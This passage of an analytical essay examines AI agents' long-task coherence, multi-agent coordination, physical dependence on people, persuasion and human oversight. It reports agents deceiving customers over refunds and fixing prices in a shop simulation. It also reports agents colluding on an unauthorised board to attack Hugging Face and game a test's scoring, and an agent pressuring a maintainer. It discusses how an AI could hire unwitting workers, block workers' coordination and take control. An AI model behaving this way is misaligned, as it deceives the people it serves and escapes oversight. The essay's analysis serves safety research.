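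Retries help less than the table implies, because attempts by the same system aren't independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed group, its average success rate was 50%. If attempts were independent, ten tries at that rate would almost guarantee a success on any task. But this agent would succeed on only about two-thirds of the tasks in ten tries, because it would keep failing the other third.

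METR's tests are also fairly forgiving. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises them as unrealistic and quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks are "punishing". A system that does well on them might do much worse at a task where it can't recover from its first error.

### The length of task AI can finish

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can run. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

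METR would class a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, observed that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

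One simple explanation is that an agent has the same chance of going fatally wrong in every minute of a task. Margondai and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that a model of this kind fits METR's data. If the failure rate is $\lambda$, the agent gets through a task of length $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Setting this equal to 0.8 and to 0.5 gives the two horizons, and their ratio is

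$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln(1/0.5)} \approx 0.32.$$

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, whatever that rate is. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, METR (2026) lists a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its original set of tasks. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

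Jaggedness could explain the shortfall. Suppose 16% of the tasks at every length include something the system simply can't do, and that it fails at a constant rate on the others. Its success rate is then $0.84e^{-\lambda t}$, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\ln(0.84/0.8)}{\ln(0.84/0.5)} \approx 0.094,$$

which predicts 27 minutes. The match is no proof, because 16% is the share that makes the numbers fit, and METR's range for the 50% figure ran from under two hours to more than 21. But it shows that a modest number of impossible tasks would be enough. GPT-5's consistent failure on a third of medium-length tasks points the same way. If this is right, part of what looks like a system losing the thread is a set of gaps in its abilities, which would also trip it up in short tasks.

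Newer models score much higher, and METR is much less sure of their scores.

| Model | 50% horizon | METR's range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first two rows use the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, and predate a correction it made in March. The third comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could show the limit of its abilities. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

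In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its charts and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts that model at about four hours on METR's 80% chart.

METR published new tests in November under a title that sums up the difficulty, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on a report in The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement instead of a checkable answer.

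Results from ordinary work are far lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate on real research tasks without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the gain may come from researchers delegating different tasks. Success also varied widely by type of work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

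Naam estimates from the companies' data that the 80% horizon for real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The horizons that people extrapolate from METR's data are hours long, 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam says that somebody who knows the project well could be up to ten times faster, but he thinks this leaves a lot of the gap unexplained.

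The real-work figures seem more relevant to how far lessons about powerful human agents apply to AI. An agent trying to get around its principal would work in a messy setting with no automatic scoring, and would have to deal with people who might change their minds halfway through.

### Running a shop and doing research

Business simulations test coherence more directly because no single step is hard. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test, a model orders stock, sets prices and pays bills for a simulated vending machine. Margondai and colleagues report that every model had some runs that fell into failure loops it couldn't get out of, even if its other runs went well. The breakdowns had no clear connection to how much text the model could hold at once, so being able to hold more might not have prevented them.

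Andon Labs, the company behind the test, followed it with Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing the year with several times the money it started with. Better coherence made the system better at running the business and also at cheating. It promised customers refunds that it never sent, and agreed on prices with the operators of competing machines.

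In Project Vend, Claude ran a real shop in Anthropic's office. In a second phase in late 2025, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools for keeping records, and the shop's finances improved. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper disciplined. This helped much less, probably because both agents ran on the same kind of model and were too accommodating.

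In research, agents are better at doing the work than at judging its quality. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model produced much the same result. Two cases are very few, but the agents evidently didn't fail by getting lost in the code. Some OpenAI researchers similarly complain that their agents lack "research taste".

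More time doesn't necessarily help agents compete with people. Margondai and colleagues report that on RE-Bench, an older set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours.

METR found a similar pattern in 2026 with newer models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already made training more than 20 times faster, and each further 1% took roughly $2,500 worth of their time. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to speed it up further. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models gained nothing. METR estimates that even the best of the six was more cost-effective than human labour only for budgets up to about $3,300,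 but it stresses that the human cost is very uncertain.

### Erratic failures and directed ones

An agent that fails at a long task might be steadily pursuing something its principal didn't want, or it might be doing things that serve no purpose at all. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which happens more.

They ran models on the same task repeatedly and divided the errors into bias, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. With squared errors, that is

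$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

Suppose a principal tells three purchasing agents to spend exactly £100. The first always spends £120. Its error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second spends £80 or £120 equally often. Its average is right and its error is all variance, so its incoherence is 1. The third spends £100 or £120 equally often. Its average is £10 too high and each result is £10 from that average, so its incoherence is 0.5. The first agent may well be deliberately overspending, while the second is just unreliable.

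Across all the tasks and leading models that Hägele and colleagues measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others, so they doubt that scale alone will eliminate the incoherence.

This is good evidence that the typical failure in a long task is an accident. It is weaker evidence against deliberate misconduct, because incoherence measures only the share of an agent's error that comes from variation in its results, and that share can rise while the agent's average error also grows. Suppose the third purchasing agent moves on to a longer task, where its average overspending doubles to £20 and the spread of its results quadruples to £40. Its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. An agent that cheated only when it noticed an opportunity would also have varied results, and would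 look more like a muddled agent than a scheming one.

### Many agents at once

The evidence so far suggests that a single AI agent in 2026 would probably botch a long and delicate plan. In April and May 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that some models completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in some of their attempts. If the steps were independent and a model could never repair a mistake, it would have to get each step right about 96% of the time to finish even three attempts in ten.

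That is impressive coherence in a field where AI is already strong. But the simulated network had no defenders responding to alarms, so the models could continue after failures that might have ended a real attack. The result shows that a model can follow a long technical plan, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could do so while someone was trying to catch it.

Running many agents together could in theory make them more reliable. Suppose three copies of a system work on each of the 32 steps and go with the majority answer. If each copy is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99.3% of the time, and the group completes the task 79% of the time instead of 19%. If half of each copy's errors are shared by all three, the group's completion rate drops to 42%. That is still better than a single copy, but voting can't correct errors that all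 the copies share, which was presumably the problem with the office shop's chief executive.

People already use AI agents in groups. Infobae reports that two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest moments. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was being scored.

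Hundreds of agents worked towards the same end despite their individual lapses. A shared board may have helped, since an agent that loses track can read what the others have written. The agents also didn't have to negotiate a common goal, because they were all taking the same test. Cooperation might be much harder for systems built by rival companies for different jobs.

The incident counts against the lesson that conspirators risk being betrayed. A human plot with 700 members would be very likely to leak, and here another 500 or so agents could have raised the alarm. But the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI did not establish until the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. If any agent did try to warn OpenAI, the warning evidently didn't get through in time. The agents discussed their plans openly with each other and left a written record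 that most human conspirators would have destroyed. OpenAI could have learned a great deal from that record if someone had read it during the attack.

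## Does the lack of physical action keep AI dependent on people?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out the whole attack over a network. They couldn't have carried a server out of the building, and robots that could do it for them barely exist. Many people find this reassuring, because an AI system without hands seems to need human help with anything physical.

Powerful people seldom use physical force themselves. A president doesn't drive the tanks, and a king may be too old to lift a sword. They have power because other people do what they say. So physical weakness alone doesn't prevent an AI system from having power. That depends on whether it could get people to obey it, or could manage without them.

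### Whom a ruler needs

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) distinguish the selectorate from the winning coalition. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In their theory, leaders with a large winning coalition focus more on effective public policy, while leaders with a small one concentrate on private rewards.

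A ruler can easily buy the support of a small coalition. Suppose he has £1 million, which he can either divide among his coalition or spend on a road worth £150 to every citizen. If the coalition has ten members, each would get £100,000 in cash and would prefer that to the road. If it has 10,000 members, each would get £100 and would prefer the road.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method in a later book by the theory's proponents biases the results by leaving out relevant variables. This is a reason to doubt how much good a large coalition does, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that a leader needs some people's support and can ignore many others.

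A winning coalition is much smaller than a workforce. A king can't eat without farmers, but he doesn't need any particular farmer, and one who refuses to sell him grain has little effect on him. The captain of the palace guard, however, could overthrow him. The people a ruler needs have power over him only if they are hard to replace or can refuse together.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could make it possible to seize power without human cooperation. A general who wants to overthrow a government today has to worry that his soldiers will stay in their barracks and officials will ignore his orders. If AI did their jobs, he wouldn't need their cooperation. The argument is mainly about small groups of people using AI, but the same automation would help an AI system acting for itself. The general would also have few people left to protect him if the AI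 turned against him.

Replacing an official who approves payments takes only software, but replacing a soldier or an electrician also takes a machine that can move around and handle things. Because AI's abilities in 2026 are uneven in this way, office workers would lose the power to stop something by refusing to do it well before soldiers and electricians would.

### What robots can and can't do

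Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, for the 12% success rate of robots on household tasks. They compare it with a human score of 100%, which is an assumption based on people doing such chores routinely. Homes are also a much harder setting for robots than a fixed position on a factory floor, because every kitchen is different.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, disagree about what holds robots back. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but they aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that the robots' "brains" are a bigger problem than their bodies.

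Lee puts more emphasis on the limits of robots' bodies. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right amount of force, and human hands have far better touch sensors. He also points out that a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

If Cotra is right, better software could make existing robots useful almost immediately, but there still wouldn't be many of them. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, it would take ten years to reach about 10 million a year. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

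AI could also depend on people to repair robots. Suppose each of 10 million robots breaks down once a week and takes a person two hours to fix. That is 20 million hours of work a week, or full-time jobs for 500,000 people. Robots could eventually repair each other, but repair is the kind of fiddly, unpredictable work they are worst at.

Lee is cautious because of his experience with simpler machines. Six years before the conversation, he saw delivery robots working well on the pavements of a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The robot company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person doing the rest.

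If an AI system can't do the physical part of a task, it depends on somebody for help, even if that part is small. But the system could try to get that help by persuading people, paying them or teaching them what to do.

### Persuading people

AI is already very good at written persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

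The table gives the average change in agreement each group of human persuaders produced, relative to the comparison group, and how far ahead AI was.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
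| Returning debaters, after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were well placed to win. Four were world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second round, 43 of them practised against the AI and looked at what it would have said in their old conversations. Still, the highest estimate for any human in these two rounds was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI.

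AI seems to have won mainly by producing more material. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Participants largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

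The AI's talent for persuasion is narrower than it first appears. A politician who wins people over usually understands what they want, but the AI's lead came from how many claims it could fit into a conversation. The experiments tested only text, and the lead might shrink or disappear in speech because people can't listen to 294 words in a second.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with a non-political chat, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p. So AI can change people's actions as well as their ratings.

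Donating 21p is still very different from obeying. The money went to a charity, which is a respectable cause, and came from a small bonus that participants had just earned, whereas a technician who lets a stranger into a server room breaks a rule and risks her job.

Rulers also need people to keep obeying. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

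So persuasion looks more useful to an AI system that needs one favour today than to one that needs a loyal staff. Talking to the same person every day might change that, but the experiments didn't test whether the effects build up. An AI can also use pressure as well as argument, as an agent did with a software maintainer in one test by the UK AI Security Institute.

### Paying people

Most employees follow their boss's instructions because they are paid to, without needing to be persuaded of anything. An AI system with money could pay people to act for it in the same way. RentAHuman, a 2026 service, lets AI agents hire people for errands. A site like this can sign up many workers without having much work for them, so the number of completed errands would be better evidence of use than the number of registered workers.

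An AI system with a bank card hardly needs a special website to hire people, because couriers, cleaners and electricians already take online bookings from customers they never meet.

An AI system that hired people would become a principal and face the same problems as other principals. A homeowner who can't see her gutters can at least see whether they overflow when it rains. An AI system that knows the physical world only through photographs its workers could fake would often have to pay too much or accept bad work. It would also depend on experts for work it couldn't judge, as human clients do.

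People can also refuse. Suppose a plan requires 20 errands, and each person the system asks has a 10% chance of becoming suspicious and saying no. If only one person can do each errand, and they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

If the system can simply ask somebody else after a refusal, it will get every errand done eventually. But each refusal creates a witness. If half of those who refuse also report the request, the chance of getting all 20 errands done before anybody reports one is

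$$\left(\frac{0.9}{1-0.1\times 0.5}\right)^{20} \approx 0.34.$$

The system's chances of success nearly triple when workers are easy to replace, even though the workers are just as suspicious as before. Its chances would be much better if the errands looked innocent, because a courier with a sealed parcel has no reason to refuse and nothing to report. This is the weakness of relying on human refusal as protection against AI. A soldier usually knows when he is being asked to storm a parliament, but a person who carries out one-twentieth of a plan may not know the plan exists.

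However, splitting a plan among 20 people means somebody has to keep track of them, notice when one is late and work out what to do about it. AI systems still do badly at long, messy jobs like this.

### Telling people what to do

Some physical work needs an expert, and experts are the most likely to recognise a dangerous request. An AI system might avoid experts by finding a willing amateur and explaining each step.

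In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory work in biology, some with help from AI and some without. Only 5.2% of those with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

If the two groups were nearly equal in size, those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with AI lowering the success rate by about nine percentage points or raising it by about six, which would have nearly doubled it. But the trial shows that AI help didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, since more than nine in ten of those who had it failed.

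The trial used models from mid-2025. Newer models may be better teachers, but they may have the same problem, because a lot of physical skill is hard to put into words. Toner gives the example of her husband, a chemist who builds parts for his own equipment. When a part doesn't quite work, he has to find out why and build another. An experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, but Toner has a hard time imagining an AI system doing this well without decades of hands-on tinkering behind it.

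Simpler work should be easier for an AI to direct. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions, and people wear cameras and are told exactly what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people affordably, although he hopes nobody would put up with it.

Even a limited version would change who has power over the AI. If only one specialist can repair a machine, that specialist can stop the work by staying at home. If anybody with an earpiece can repair it, the specialist is as replaceable as the king's farmer. The AI would need just as many people as before, but it could do without any one of them.

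### An AI that needs the power station

People who think AI's physical weakness protects us often point out that AI needs electricity. AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants. An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have a reason to keep people alive and working.

Cotra has tried to define when this reason would disappear. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and eventually replace all the machines that do these things.

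A system that could do all this but hadn't yet done it wouldn't count. If people still ran the power stations when they died, the system might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the power failed.

AI is nowhere near being able to do without people. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, observes that output in any major sector of the economy would still fall to zero if people were removed from it. Combine harvesters make farmers far more productive, but they would harvest nothing without farmers. The newsletter uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could produce anything at all in a sector by themselves, however badly. It places AI research very close to adequacy and the production of chips and power further off. AIs might therefore be able to design their own successors before they could produce the chips and power to run them.

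Cotra and Lee disagree sharply about how much further off AI self-sufficiency is. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, and his middle estimate is fifty years.

One of Lee's reasons is that much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error.

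An AI's dependence on people for electricity protects them only if its goals require it to keep running and it can predict what would shut it down. A system whose goal takes a week to achieve may not need electricity next month. A system that is very good at chemistry but poor at long-term planning could do enormous harm, and kill the people who maintain its servers, without predicting that their deaths would shut it down.

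An AI system could also misjudge whether it still needed people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. The system might not be sure either.

More importantly, needing people is compatible with controlling them. Feudal lords depended on peasants for food, yet kept power over them for centuries. To keep that power, they needed the loyalty of armed men. Cotra herself thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did important physical jobs. The need for human labour is a good reason to doubt that an AI would soon kill everybody on purpose, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could take control.

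Workers can turn their usefulness into power by jointly refusing to work, as trade unions do. Suppose 1,000 technicians look after an AI system's data centres, and 700 are enough to keep them going. If 200 technicians walk out, the data centres keep running and those 200 lose their jobs. If 301 walk out, the system starts to fail. Each technician therefore needs to know that about 300 others will join her before she walks out. An AI system that carried the technicians' messages or ran their payroll would be well placed to keep her from finding out.

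The number of people AI needs also matters. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. If the figure were 30 million and machines did 99% of the work, 300,000 people would still be needed. Lee points out that they would also be spread around the world, because a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. Cotra worries more about the number falling to thousands or hundreds, because an AI could then get by with a small group of willing or coerced people.

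She wants researchers to map the whole process of producing and running AI, and to track how many people it can't do without. They would also need to record how hard those people are to replace. A few hundred engineers who know each other and could all stop work on the same day might be a stronger check on an AI than ten million labourers it could swap for one another.

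## Can people still catch the errors AI makes?

Before technicians can use a walkout to stop an AI system, somebody has to notice that the system is doing something wrong. Every kind of supervision requires this. For example, the homeowner's photograph cut the gutter man's rent only because she could tell a clear gutter from a blocked one.

People might still catch the errors of an AI that is better than they are at a task, because AI abilities are uneven. Suppose an AI proofreader misses 5 of the 100 mistakes in a book and a human proofreader misses 20. If she catches the 5 that the AI missed, the two together find every mistake, but if those 5 are among her 20, she adds nothing. Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where people and AI err on different items, so that a good combination could do better than either alone.

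### People and AI on the same questions

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for complementarity in work that an overseer of AI might do. They assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets and paid 416 online workers to answer them. Some questions asked whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, some asked whether a household robot should carry out a request, and others asked about plain facts. Three people answered each question separately, and their most common answer became the committee's answer.

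The committees were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time, but often on different questions.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because using the people's answer there would correct an AI error. They call the 15.5% the risk, because using the people's answer there would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Somebody who always knew whom to believe would be right on every question except the 22.0% that both got wrong, so their accuracy would be

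$$65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%.$$

People have fewer chances to correct the AI than they would if their errors were unrelated to its errors. In that case, people would have been right and the AI wrong on $0.625 \times 0.347 \approx 21.7\%$ of questions. Much of what is hard for the AI is evidently hard for people too.

Even so, people complemented Sonnet better than a second AI model would have. On the questions set aside for testing, choosing perfectly between the answers of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have given 74.9% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for Sonnet and the committees. Gemini was about as accurate as the committees but more likely to make the same mistakes as Sonnet.

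The 12.7% doesn't describe ordinary work, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which both sides make mistakes. They reviewed more than forty candidates, and the most common reason for dropping one was that AI already did too well on it. For example, AI scored 95.8% on a test of spotting hidden flaws in code. If an AI is right on 98% of questions, people can correct at most 2% of its answers. The leading systems of late 2026 were also stronger than both models tested, so they would presumably leave people less to correct.

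### When AI helps the checker

People who review AI work usually see the AI's judgment. Shi and colleagues tested two ways of presenting it. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| Help | People's accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right | People's overall accuracy |
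|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | up 7.3 points | fell from 62.5% to 61.7% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | fell from 36.2% to 21.8% | up 11.5 points | rose from 62.5% to 64.5% |

When people were given suggested answers, the overall figures barely changed, but the share of questions on which they could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

One question showed a conversation in which an assistant told a user that their "demographic trend" made an eating disorder less likely, which assumed the user was male. The assistant then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three people working without help called this deceptive. Of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions, two chose its preferred answer, that the message was honest, although the right answer was also on the list.

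These comparisons are observational, because Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study with different people, and their records don't establish random assignment. Some of the fall could therefore reflect who took part. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern in an earlier study from the same research programme, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could not be distinguished from chance.

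A simple precaution would be to have reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. Another would be to show them the evidence without the AI's verdict, which Shi and colleagues report worked better in an earlier fact-checking experiment. Both would take longer than approving a finished answer after a quick look.

### Choosing whom to believe

A principal could also collect both answers independently and use a rule to choose between them. Exactly one side was right on 28.2% of the questions, and on those the AI was right 55% of the time, so a rule would have to pick the right side more often than that to beat always trusting the AI. Tossing a coin on those questions would give an overall accuracy of 63.9%, while a rule that picked the right side 70% of the time would give 69.5%.

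Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and answer source. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Across all the test questions, the best results for Sonnet and unaided people combined beat Sonnet alone by about one point, out of a possible twelve.

Most of the rules relied on confidence, which was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers were picked at random, Sonnet had stated more confidence in the right one about 73% of the time. For Gemini the figure was 68%. Agreement among the three people was an even weaker guide, at 64%.

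Repeating a question doesn't catch all of the AI's errors. The researchers asked the models each question five times, and on unsafe household tasks Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times to 39 questions that the committees got right. A rule that calls in a person only when the AI's answers vary would miss all 39. Xu and colleagues found that on tests of deception, their model's confidence carried no information about whether it was right. Their best rule gained 0.4 points over the AI alone.

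### What earlier experiments found

These disappointing results are consistent with earlier experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. That is a loss of 2.3 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

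The average combines gains and losses. According to Margondai and colleagues, combinations of people and AI gained 0.46 standard deviations where the people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better, which is the situation of a person supervising a superhuman system.

Most of those experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's language models, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. Humans working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. That is no sign of improvement, although only a minority of the experiments had tested the AI alone, which the comparison requires. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so errors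 by the agents could have shifted the figure.

One objection is that the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanations but not the right answers, human-AI combinations performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants saw both, combinations performed 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range includes zero. No experiment had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap.

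People may need to see an AI fail before they can learn where it fails. But they get the least feedback on the tasks that are hardest to supervise, such as business strategy.

### Experts in their own field

Crowdworkers may be poor stand-ins for an engineer reviewing software or a doctor reading scans. In OpenAI's 2025 GDPval test, professionals with an average of fourteen years of experience compared AI work with a colleague's without knowing which was which. The test covered 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Margondai and colleagues report that the professionals judged the best model's work as good or better in just under half of the comparisons, but that agreement among them was limited.

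So experts could still often tell that the human work was better. But a grader can prefer one report to another without finding the mistakes in it, and might well prefer a clearly written report that contains a wrong figure. The researchers who rejected two AI-written answers to the questions behind their own papers had an easier job because they had already worked out answers themselves, but a principal who has already done that saves no work by delegating.

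Experts also follow bad advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was roughly 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when they were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists were affected, though less than the others.

Experts might lose the skill of checking if they stop doing the work. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI assistance became routine, and in 22.4% of unassisted colonoscopies afterwards. Only nineteen doctors took part, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the detection rate, so the decline may not reflect a loss of skill.

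### Which errors people catch

People caught many household dangers that Sonnet missed. Excluding long sequences of chores, they correctly refused 48 dangerous requests that Sonnet would have let the robot carry out, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. Sonnet did better on safe requests, correctly accepting 15 that people refused, while people correctly accepted 1 that Sonnet refused.

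Part of this difference is that people were readier to refuse. A developer could get some of the same benefit by making Sonnet more cautious. But here nobody needs to know who is right. If the robot refuses whenever either of them objects, it avoids 48 dangerous acts that Sonnet alone would have allowed, at the price of 15 needless refusals. That is a good bargain if the danger is a fire and a needless refusal means loading the dishwasher yourself. (In a real home, where dangerous requests are presumably much rarer than in the test, there would be many more needless refusals for each fire avoided.)

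Banks use the same principle when they require two signatures on a large payment. This is probably the best way to use a human checker whose errors differ from the AI's. Average accuracy understates its value because it counts a serious error, such as a fire, the same as a minor one, such as an unwashed plate.

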